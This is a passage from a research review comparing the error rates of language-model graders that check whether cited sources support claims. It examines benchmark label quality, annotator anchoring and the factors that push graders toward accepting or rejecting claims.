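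The benchmark has four labels and counts "partially supported" as a wrong answer, which makes the graders look stricter. Across all search methods, GPT-5-mini fully accepted 83.1% of the claims and called another 9.5% partially supported. If partial support counted as correct, GPT-5-mini's false negative rate would fall from 16.9% to 7.4%.

Hobbs and Hinson describe similar rejections by their own checker. AI agents read 30 of its errors on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, and found that its wrong rejections mostly came from refusing a fair paraphrase or from a trivial missing detail. No person checked the agents' reading, so it is weaker evidence than the 150 errors that people inspected.

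### Same claims, different models

Two studies from November 2026 gave several models the same claims, evidence and instruction, which is the clearest way to test whether the choice of model matters.

Hobbs and Hinson drew a sample of 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset, with supported and unsupported claims as evenly balanced as the data allowed. They ran a third model, Reader C, on this sample with the same instruction they gave the two decision models. They describe Reader C only as a general-purpose frontier model.

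*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, all three models received the same five sentences, which a search program picked from the source. The models answered "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The table counts the last two as rejections, which leaves 858 supported and 1,177 unsupported claims.

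| Claims | Grader | FPR | FNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact sample | Reader A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | Reader B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| LLM-AggreFact sample | Reader C | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Scientific claims | Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 37% | 80% |
| Scientific claims | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 26% | 83% |
| Scientific claims | Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 18% | 81% |

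Within each study, the models are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, with balanced accuracy differing by at most three points, but they differ a lot in how often they make each kind of error. Reader C accepts far fewer unsupported claims than the decision models, but it rejects about twice as many supported ones. Qwen3 accepted 37 of the 1,177 unsupported scientific claims and Mistral accepted 236, but Qwen3 rejected twice as many supported claims as Mistral. Hobbs and Hinson also cite an earlier test by Do Rosario and Atef on 495 claims from the same benchmark, in which a decision model and a frontier model had statistically equal accuracy but made different errors.

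Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues rank Qwen3 clearly first because they score all three verdicts and Qwen3 is much better at recognizing contradictions. That skill matters little when a grader only has to accept or reject claims. Mistral labeled 57 contradicted claims as supported and Qwen3 only 2, but both numbers are small compared with the total of 1,177 unsupported claims.

The scientific study has two limits. First, the five sentences given to the models sometimes left out the evidence, so some rejections of supported claims were correct given those sentences. In tuning, the search program missed every relevant sentence for about 6% of claims. This affects all three models equally, so they can still be compared. Second, all the "not enough evidence" claims come from a clinical dataset and all the contradicted ones from a general scientific dataset, so the false positive rates mostly describe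 clinical claims.

Stronger models are not consistently stricter in these results. Reader C is stricter than the decision models, and in Leung and colleagues' results, the larger Anthropic and Google models are stricter than the smaller ones. But in the tests with the full text of a paper, o4-mini rejected fewer supported claims than any other grader, including two much smaller ones.

### Planted and natural errors

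The mistakes in LLM-AggreFact occurred naturally, while Leung and colleagues planted most of theirs. Planted errors might be easier to spot, which would explain why their graders accepted so few.

Planting errors can affect only how many unsupported claims the graders accept. It can't explain the high false negative rates, because those come only from supported claims, which contain no planted errors. Each grader also judged every claim in a separate call, so an obvious error elsewhere in the report could not have made it more likely to reject a supported claim.

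*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that the kind of error matters when models check legal citations. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and introduced three kinds of error. The easiest to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, a harder one substituted another case cited nearby in the same document, and the hardest changed only the page number. When a citation gave a page, the model saw only that page's text and had to decide whether it supported the statement in the opinion or brief.

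Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among them, converted so that "supported" is the positive class.

| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case accepted (FPR) | 0.2–5.2% | 0–7.0% |
| Nearby case accepted (FPR) | 7.0–26.4% | not tested |
| Wrong page accepted (FPR) | 39.4–63.5% | 17.3–48.5% |
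| Valid citation rejected (FNR) | 4.1–43.7% | 5.4–52.0% |

Every row of a column uses the same models, prompt and valid citations, so only the type of error can explain the rise. A model that catches nearly every citation to an unrelated case may still accept half of the citations to the wrong page. Some of the altered pages may support the statement. Three legal analysts labeled a small sample without seeing the expected answers, and they agreed with those answers 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the expected answers may therefore be wrong, but too few to explain all the wrong pages that the models accepted in court opinions.

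Planted errors can also be very easy to detect. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had a model write 849 supported claims about decisions of New York's highest court, then turn them into 2,547 unsupported ones. Seven models judged the claims against the full decisions. The best gave the right verdict on about 97% of all the claims, so it accepted at most about 4% of the unsupported ones. The models had more trouble with claims that the decision never mentions than with claims that it contradicts, and the most trouble with plausible precedents that the court did not cite.

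False positive rates for planted legal errors range from a few percent to more than 60%. Rates for natural errors vary just as widely, from 11% on FactCheck-GPT to 71% on AggreFact-CNN. In both cases, graders do worst when the claim is nearly right or the source is on the same subject, probably partly because the claim and source share wording. How closely the claim resembles the source seems to matter more than whether someone planted the error.

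Leung and colleagues' data provide the best comparison within one study, although they did not design the study for that purpose. They edited about 60% of the claims, or roughly 375, but the final labels mark 509 as unsupported, so about 135 unsupported claims must have been in the report before editing. The eight graders made 248 false positives in total. Even if all of these were on the 135 unedited claims, the graders would have accepted an average of only 23% of those claims, below the average of about a third for the decision models on LLM-AggreFact. These graders were therefore strict with natural citation errors as well, though those errors may have been easy to catch, such as a link to a page that doesn't mention the claim at all.

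In ordinary use, graders often flag different citations as unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares three graders on 300 citations from a system that writes scientific overviews. GPT-4o flagged 20 citations and AttrScore, a checker built for citations, flagged 13, but only 5 were flagged by both. DeBERTa, an entailment model, flagged 53, including 11 that GPT-4o also flagged. These citations have no human labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o missed about 40 bad citations or DeBERTa rejected about 40 good ones.

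### What the prompt asks and what the grader reads

Four of the models that Leung and colleagues tested also appear in Verma's study. The table compares their results on the citation report with their results on court opinions in which only the page number is wrong.

| Grader | Citation report: FPR | Citation report: FNR | Court opinions, wrong page: FPR | Court opinions: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
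| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 32.2% | 63.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 36.5% | 55.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.9% | 33.0% | 56.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 45.2% | 43.7% | 11.0% |

All four models were strict in one study and lenient in the other. In the citation report, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a third of the supported claims. On court opinions, it had the lowest false negative rate of all fourteen configurations and the highest false positive rate for wrong pages. None of the models here consistently leans toward accepting or rejecting claims, so a developer can't look up a model's tendency and rely on it.

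The difficulty of the wrong-page errors explains much of the difference in false positive rates, but not the difference in false negative rates, which may be due to the prompts. Leung and colleagues told their graders to check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates in a claim appear on the page. Verma asked whether a citation is "on point", meaning that the cited text supports the statement. The other two studies with high false negative rates also used demanding prompts. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues required "clear and sufficient evidence that fully substantiates the claim", and Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues told their models to watch numbers, units and qualifiers closely.

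These results fit the idea that demanding prompts produce strict graders but don't prove it, because the documents and labels also differ between the studies. Mistral, however, accepted a fifth of the unsupported scientific claims under the same demanding prompt that made Qwen3 so strict. Hobbs and Hinson don't disclose their prompts, so nobody can check whether a looser instruction contributed to the leniency of the decision models. Verma provides the most direct evidence, having changed only the prompt. When told to verify support on the cited page, the models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations.

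The other candidate is the text that the grader has to read. GPT-5-mini appears in three of the studies, and its false negative rate falls as the text gets shorter and closer to the evidence:

- 33% when it read whole web pages in the citation report
- 21% when it read full scientific papers
- 10% on court opinions and 14% on briefs, where it usually read only the cited page
- 4% when it read the exact paragraph

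Only the second and last figures come from the same claims and prompt, so only comparing those two isolates the effect of the text.

Long sources don't always make a grader strict, though. In AggreFact-CNN the source is a full news article, and the decision models reject only 2% to 3% of the supported summaries. A summary usually repeats an article's main points, which are easy to find, whereas a citation may depend on a single sentence anywhere on the page.

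Studies that combine searching and grading can make a grader look worse than it is, because the search program's mistakes count against the grader. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence a search program had found with evidence chosen by human annotators, and the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points across four fact-checking datasets. They don't separate the two kinds of error, so the gain may include fewer wrong acceptances as well as fewer wrong rejections.

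More reasoning may reduce false positives without increasing false negatives. In Verma's test, GPT-5.4 accepted 51.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions when it answered directly and 40.2% when it reasoned at length first. Its false negative rate also fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.1%. On legal briefs, the share of wrong pages it accepted fell from 36% to 18%, while the share of valid citations it rejected stayed almost the same. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest named models for which any of these studies reports both error rates, and their makers have since released newer models.

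### The share of claims that are supported

The studies also differ in the share of claims that are supported. It is 78% for the test claims in LLM-AggreFact, 42% for the scientific claims, and 18% for the claims in the citation report. This share cannot directly change the error rates, but it could indicate what the unsupported claims are like.

The LLM-AggreFact results fit that idea. In the three datasets where less than a third of the claims are supported (REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT and WiCE), Readers A and B both accept about 17% of the unsupported claims on average. In the six where more than 70% are supported, they accept about 44%. RAGTruth is the main exception, with 92% of its claims supported and false positive rates of only 17% and 21%. A likely reason for the pattern is that unsupported claims in mostly faithful text tend to be small slips, which are hard to notice, whereas in datasets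 where most claims are unsupported, the source often has little to do with the claim. The citation report also fits the pattern, with a low base rate and low false positive rates.

Reader A was slightly strict across LLM-AggreFact as a whole, wrongly rejecting about 2,340 claims and wrongly accepting about 1,690. It made more wrong rejections despite its high false positive rate because most claims in the test set are supported.

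## How far the human labels can be trusted

Reader A's 1,690 false positives on LLM-AggreFact are counted against human labels, and some of those labels are mistaken. If an annotator overlooks the sentence that supports a claim and marks the claim unsupported, a grader that correctly accepts the claim is scored as making a false positive.

If a share $e$ of the "unsupported" labels are wrong, and the grader treats those claims like any other supported ones, then

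$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-e)\cdot FPR + e\cdot TPR$$

A grader that accepts 90% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones would have a measured false positive rate of 34% if a quarter of the "unsupported" labels were wrong. That is about the same as the decision models' average on LLM-AggreFact.

When most claims are supported, a few mistakes are enough to produce such a share. Suppose 920 of 1,000 claims are supported, and an annotator catches all 80 unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 2% of the supported ones. The annotator would then label about 98 claims "unsupported", and about 18 of those labels, nearly a fifth, would be wrong.

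Annotators can also miss an unsupported detail and mark the claim supported. A grader that catches the detail is then scored as making a false negative, and one that misses it is scored as correct.

### Humans and GPT-4o on the same citations

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a direct comparison. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *Judging the Judges*) examined 45 submissions from systems that search for passages and write cited answers. The answers covered 36 topics from Bing search logs. To save money, the study checked each sentence only against the first passage it cites, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long.

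Trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o each gave one of three verdicts: full support if the passage backs everything in the sentence, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none. On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch.

| Verdict | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 (40.8%) | 3,110 (46.1%) |
| Partial support | 1,652 (24.5%) | 2,421 (35.9%) |
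| No support | 2,338 (34.7%) | 1,211 (18.0%) |

The assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did. The two gave the same verdict on 56% of the pairs, and where they differed, GPT-4o usually judged the claim better supported. They still ranked the 45 submissions in a similar order.

Whether GPT-4o was too lenient depends on how we count partial support. The published shares let us calculate the error rates both ways. If only full support counts as supported, GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 27% of the unsupported pairs and wrongly rejected about 26% of the supported ones. If partial support also counts, it wrongly accepted about 60% of the unsupported pairs and wrongly rejected about 7% of the supported ones. In the most common disagreement, which made up 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" and the assessor chose "no support".

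To find out whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 randomly chosen disagreements from scratch. On the 22 topics above, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and chose a verdict that neither had given 18% of the time. They agreed with the assessor 31% of the time, about as often as if they had picked one of the three verdicts at random.

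As a rough extrapolation, suppose the second human was always right and every verdict on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed was correct. GPT-4o would then have been right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

The second human was also more generous than GPT-4o, judging half of the disputed pairs fully supported. GPT-4o gave that label to only about 40% of them, a figure inferred from the published shares.

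This is the judgment of one person, who may have made mistakes too. Llama 3.1 405B's judgments of the same pairs matched GPT-4o's even more closely, but that could reflect tendencies that language models share.

Thakur and colleagues also looked at the mistakes on each side and found that the assessors' came mainly from careless reading. Assessors sometimes chose "no support" when the passage stated the information directly, in the middle or near the end. For example, one assessor chose "no support" for an answer saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages as 19. Occasionally an assessor marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, possibly because they already knew the topic.

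GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and missed details near the end of a sentence. It also labeled passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence. These mistakes mostly make it too lenient. But in both GPT-4o errors that the paper prints in full, the model chose "partial" where "full" was correct.

### Better labels or anchoring

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. Exact agreement on these 4,165 pairs was 72%, compared with 56% when assessors hadn't seen the verdict. The verdicts may have helped assessors notice evidence they would otherwise have missed, or the assessors may have just gone along with them, which psychologists call anchoring.

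Assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its verdicts because of the partial cases. Pairs with "partial" from GPT-4o and "no support" from the assessor fell from 15.1% of the total when assessors worked from scratch to about 8.5% when they saw the verdict. These are borderline cases, where people have the least reason to insist on their own view. Pairs with "full support" from GPT-4o and "no support" from the assessor went from 5.9% to 6.3%, but they should have become less common if the verdicts had helped assessors find overlooked evidence.

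The disagreements that remained also suggest anchoring. When the assessor had seen GPT-4o's verdict and overruled it, the second human also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor, by 52% to 37%, even though an assessor who overrules a verdict should have a good reason.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups contain different topics, which may not be equally hard. To settle this, someone would have to re-judge pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, since that is where anchored mistakes would be. The next year's track won't settle it either. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a support evaluation that compares assessors' own verdicts with those of GPT-OSS 120B and has no condition in which assessors see the model's verdict.

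A controlled experiment on a different task found that a model's suggestions strongly anchored human labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes. When the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap between their majority choices and the model's rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The effect is probably smaller when people judge whether a source supports a claim, because choosing themes is subjective and these workers were not trained assessors.

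A grader looks more accurate than it is when human assessors see its verdicts before labeling. If only full support counts as supported, GPT-4o's false positive rate was about 21% against labels from assessors who had seen its verdicts and 27% against labels made from scratch. Its false negative rates were 14% and 26%, respectively. The citation test by Leung and colleagues could have the same problem, since models proposed its labels.

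One precaution is to have annotators record their own judgment before they see any model output, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes.

### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmark datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. The sample had about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They had already used a language model to remove claims that nobody could check in isolation, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept."

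Four models then judged every example, and the researchers kept the roughly 40% where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Another model checked the reasoning behind the disagreeing verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. People reviewed only the 344 examples that passed all three checks.

Two of the paper's authors read each of these examples along with the model's reasoning and decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, and they went back over many of the rest. In the end they found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 examples), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 mistakes by the models.

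The corrected examples, together with those that needed no change, form a dataset called ClearFacts. The ambiguous ones form a separate dataset, GrayFacts. Most of the changes affected claims labeled as unsupported, which fell from 869 to 693, while supported claims rose from 872 to 897. (The starting totals, as printed, leave out eight examples.)

The losses also varied widely across datasets. The table shows them alongside the false positive rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for Reader A.

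| Dataset | Reader A's FPR | "Unsupported" labels before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 63.2% | 47 | 21 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 52.9% | 50 | 31 |
| ExpertQA | 48.7% | 50 | 29 |
| ClaimVerify | 44.8% | 50 | 35 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 35.3% | 50 | 33 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 24.9% | 50 | 49 |
| LFQA | 24.8% | 50 | 41 |
| RAGTruth | 21.1% | 50 | 43 |
| REVEAL | 19.2% | 50 | 42 |
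| WiCE | 16.6% | 50 | 44 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 16.1% | 50 | 46 |

Reader A accepts the most unsupported claims on the same five datasets that lost the most "unsupported" labels. Those five lost between 30% and 55% of these labels, and the other six lost between 2% and 18%. Bad labels could therefore explain part of the very high false positive rates on news and meeting summaries.

But the selection method would produce some of this pattern even if the labels were equally good in every dataset. People re-examined an example only if a model disagreed with its label, so they checked more examples from datasets where models accept many claims labeled unsupported. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the data, and re-examination could only move labels toward the models' verdicts. The annotators also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have anchored their judgments.

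Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the sample and did not check every example.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

The ambiguous examples show that careful readers can disagree about what follows from a source. Seo and colleagues sort all but 2.5% of them into four main kinds.

| Kind | Share | What makes it debatable | Example |
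|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or only hints at the answer | The document names only "Richardson", and the claim is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning | A company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offense, and the claim is that it apologized |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from outside the document | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim says the language has the Spanish ñ |
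| Numerical | 10.1% | The answer depends on how much rounding is acceptable | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says around 198 |

More careful annotation won't settle these cases unless the instructions also become more specific. For example, a rule could allow graders to use common knowledge but not to fill in a missing first name. Without such a rule, the same kind of claim can get different labels in two datasets.

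Graders disagree about these claims too. Without worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 accepted about 86% of GrayFacts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 56%. The two gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

On GrayFacts, o1's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two classes) was only 9.4 out of 100 against the original labels. Since o1 accepted most of these claims, a score this low means the original annotators had marked most of them unsupported. Accepting any of those claims counted as a false positive, even though the claim was open to debate.

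This also changed the graders' ranking. On the original data, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine, ahead of o1. On ClearFacts it fell to fifth, behind o1 and two open reasoning models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck had accepted only 56% of the ambiguous claims, so the annotators' labels for those claims had lowered its original score less than o1's.

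### Mistakes that hide unsupported claims

Annotators also accept claims that they should reject. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined news summaries from an existing dataset. They had a language model list as many possible errors as it could, then decided themselves which were real. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had marked as consistent with the source, 128 contained unsupported content. The researchers also dropped 181 examples from the whole set because they could not decide whether the suggested errors were real.

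Scored against the original labels, a grader would have made no mistakes by accepting those 128 summaries and 128 false negatives by rejecting them. Label errors like these make graders look less lenient than they are. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found a similar problem in medical text, where annotators on a first reading missed major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed.

The human mistakes that researchers find depend partly on how they search. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked a model to search for errors and found many unsupported details that people had missed. Seo and colleagues started from cases where the human labels disagreed with models that tend to accept ambiguous claims, and most of the labels they changed were for claims that people had rejected. Neither result shows whether people more often accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones overall.

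Reference labels can also be wrong when no person made them. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false claim in the passages for each of 275 questions and had three models write answers from the altered passages. The same models then checked every answer against the original passages. The reference labels came from one of the three, GPT-5.4, which recorded in a separate step whether each answer repeated the planted claim.

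The paper treats a flagged error as the positive case, so its false positives are false negatives in this report. These are answers that the grader rejected but the reference label counted as good. Going by the labels, the false negative rate is about 19% and the false positive rate is about 17%.

A reviewer read 25 of the 209 apparent false negatives and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases, the answer avoided the planted claim but contained a different error, which the grader found. For example, one answer attributed a lease accounting rule to changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the source credited a different body. The label was wrong in two other cases, and the remaining case was unclear.

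The reviewer also read nine apparent false positives, in which a grader had accepted an answer that supposedly repeated the planted claim. The grader was wrong in six of them, and in the other three the answer had not repeated the claim.

The study therefore gives more reason to doubt findings of over-rejection than findings of over-endorsement. With only 25 cases, the true share of wrongful rejections among such flags could be as high as about 12%. One person made all these decisions, applied a strict standard, and read cases chosen to explain the disagreements, not a representative sample of them. The same flaw could affect any test that labels an answer by whether it contains one particular planted error. It matters less in Leung and colleagues' citation test, where the labels also covered unplanted errors.

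### How much over-endorsement is left

The results for ClearFacts allow a rough estimate of how much the bad labels matter. Seo and colleagues report enough scores to calculate both error rates before and after the cleaning for two small checkers, MiniCheck and ClearCheck. They trained ClearCheck themselves.

| Checker | FPR before | FPR after | FNR before | FNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 28% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
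| ClearCheck 8B | 33% | 17% | 20% | 15% |

Cleaning the labels nearly halves both checkers' false positive rates but lowers their false negative rates by only a few points. On the cleaned data, MiniCheck rejects supported claims more often than it accepts unsupported ones, and ClearCheck makes the two errors at about the same rate.

The true false positive rates on these examples are probably higher than the cleaned figures, because the cleaning could only change labels to match the models' verdicts and left out the ambiguous claims. ClearCheck may have benefited most, since it was trained on outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the four models used in selecting the examples. If annotators also missed unsupported details in claims that the checkers marked as supported, even the uncleaned figures could be too low.

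The average false positive rate of about a third on LLM-AggreFact is weak evidence that current graders accept a third of unsupported claims. The rates of 63% to 71% on AggreFact-CNN are weaker evidence still, because the cleaning removed or changed more than half of the "unsupported" labels sampled from that dataset.

The evidence from altered legal citations is more reliable, because labeling a citation as unsupported didn't depend on anyone noticing an error. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 63.5% of the citations to the wrong page in court opinions. The legal analysts' disagreements with the expected answers might suggest that 16% of those pages did support the statement. Even then, the model's true false positive rate would be about 57%, by the formula at the start of this section.

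## What pushes a grader towards accepting or rejecting

Claude Opus 4.6 accepted wrong pages far more often than label errors could explain, so something in the claims, the sources or the model must be affecting its verdicts. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments that change one thing and rerun the same grader. In these experiments, graders reject more supported claims when a program splits the source into chunks, or when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. They accept more unsupported claims when the source is on a similar topic to the claim. The evidence that wording shared by the claim and the source affects verdicts is only correlational in support grading itself. The ideas that graders tend to agree in general, or favor text from their own model family, are still largely conjecture.

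### Shared words

Suppose a source reads "The council approved the new budget but postponed the vote on parking fees." The claim "The council approved the new parking fees" is unsupported, yet five of its six pairs of neighboring words appear in the source. The claim "Councillors passed a spending plan" is supported but shares no word pair with the source. A grader that relied on shared wording would wrongly accept the first claim and reject the second.

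Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's word pairs that also occur in the document. Within each type of task, they sorted the claims into five groups by overlap and compared the error rates. The graders often missed unsupported claims with high overlap, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. They also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low. Relying on overlap could therefore cause both false positives on copied text and false negatives on paraphrases.

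This is a correlation, because Godbole and Jia did not reword any claims. An unsupported claim that copies most of its words from the source usually contains a small error, which any reader could miss. A supported claim that shares few words with the source may require an inference. Wrong labels could also add to the pattern, since an "unsupported" label on a claim that nearly repeats its source may well be mistaken.

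Graders' tendency to accept claims may come from their training data. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that in datasets for teaching entailment, "follows" is usually the right answer when the two texts share most of their words, or when the second is more than five words shorter than the first. Almost every claim is much shorter than its source, so a model that had learned the length cue would lean towards acceptance in nearly every support check. How strongly current graders rely on this cue is unknown.

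*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct experiment on a related task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The researchers took passages that both people and models had called irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence only mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words, and another just repeated the query. Repeating the query was enough for Gemma 3 4B to give most of the passages the top mark, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were less affected. When the added sentence answered the query without using its words, most models gave only a middling mark. The added words did cause higher marks, but all four models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and relevance is a looser standard than support.

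Entailment models may depend especially on wording. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, built a grader from one, and it found errors in RAGTruth answers about as well as a chat model did. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources more, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely better than guessing. The two kinds of text also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that wording is the cause.

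### A shared topic

A source can discuss the right subject without supporting the claim. In an example from Verma's legal citation test, a legal text cites a 1993 decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371. Page 371 describes the competition among casinos in Atlantic City and does not state the principle. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, and its explanation quoted a sentence about context that is not on the page.

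In about two-thirds of the altered citations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, its explanation claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation from the cited case. When GPT-5 accepted one of these, the quotation was missing from the page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have caught most of these errors.

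Wrong acceptances jumped when Verma cited the wrong page of the same decision instead of an unrelated case. Because only the citation changed, this is good evidence that similarity between claim and source causes wrong acceptances. The test can't separate the effect of a shared topic from that of shared names and vocabulary, because two pages of one decision have all of these in common. GPT-5 may also have seen the whole decision in training, so its invented quotation could be a distorted memory of another page.

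Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar shortcut when models checked whether a cited internet standard was still in force. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of an older standard and a newer one, the models usually noticed when the newer standard had replaced the older one. They sometimes also reported a replacement when the newer standard only amended the older one, and every time they made this mistake, the two titles were nearly identical. An unplanned analysis suggests that the models treat resemblance between documents as evidence of replacement.

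### One wrong detail

Suppose a source says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £6 million, and a claim gives the same cost but says the bridge opened in 1923. Graders miss small errors like this more often than larger ones. In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, graders caught fewer of the subtle planted errors than of the reversed claims, and at TREC, GPT-4o missed details near the end of a sentence.

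*Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the source instead of the claim. The experiment removed a value from every passage that a question-answering system could read. If the system's answer still contained the original value, it must have come from the model's memory. An entailment model then scored how well the cited passage supported each claim. It could not distinguish memory-based claims from passage-based ones, and it gave the memory-based claims a higher average score (0.33 against 0.21), even though none of their 35 cited passages contained the claimed value.

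Both averages are below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the entailment model would have rejected many claims of both kinds. The result shows that the model missed the changed value, not that it accepted most of the bad claims. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 35 claims from memory.

The effect of extra facts in a claim should depend on how the grader judges them. A grader that forms an overall impression will be lenient with long claims, because a claim with one wrong fact in five is still mostly right. A grader that checks each fact separately will be strict with long claims, because wrongly rejecting one fact is enough to fail the whole claim. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and these mistakes are independent, it will accept only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of supported claims with five facts.

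There are signs that graders are pushed both towards accepting and towards rejecting. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which covers scientific citations, suggests but does not measure that a model may give unequal weight to the facts in one sentence. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found graders withholding full support because they could not find one exact count or score. It is well established that small errors are harder to catch, but not how a grader weighs the parts of a claim.

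### Long and split sources

Suppose a report begins with "The trial enrolled 400 patients" and includes "Twelve patients dropped out" many pages later. The whole report supports the claim "Twelve of the 400 patients dropped out." But if a pipeline splits the report into chunks and checks the claim against each one separately, it will reject the claim when the two sentences are in different chunks, because no single chunk supports it.

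Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B on whole documents and on the same documents split into chunks of 500 tokens (word pieces). In documents long enough for splitting to matter, it made the grader call claims supported 6% less often on average. The grader accepted fewer supported claims and fewer unsupported ones.

They then checked which claims splitting affected most, using the difference

$$\text{overlap with the whole document} - \text{highest overlap with any one chunk}$$

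where overlap is again the share of the claim's word pairs that appear in the text. In the example about the trial, the claim has six word pairs. Three appear in the whole report, but at most two appear in any one chunk, so the difference is 1/6. A positive difference means that the claim draws words from more than one chunk. Among these claims, more than 10% of the verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way. When the difference was zero, verdicts changed much less.

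The grader and the claims stayed the same, so splitting caused the extra rejections. In principle, splitting could also make a grader more lenient, because each extra chunk is another chance to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. With a 3% chance of this mistake per chunk and ten independent chunks, the grader would accept an unsupported claim 26% of the time. In Godbole and Jia's results, the loss of context outweighed this effect.

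A grader that reads the whole source avoids the problem but has to find the evidence, which graders often failed to do in the tests with full scientific papers. Irrelevant text seems to do less harm when the right passage is easy to recognize. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the true source with two to ten unrelated documents, the share of errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

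The model found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest nearly tripled the false alarms. A grader often needs little of the source, then, but without the relevant sentences it will reject claims that the full source supports.

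### Knowledge from training

A grader that learned in training that James Gregory worked with Taylor series may accept that claim even when the cited textbook never mentions him. Training can also lead a grader to reject a claim that repeats the source exactly, if the source contradicts what the grader learned.

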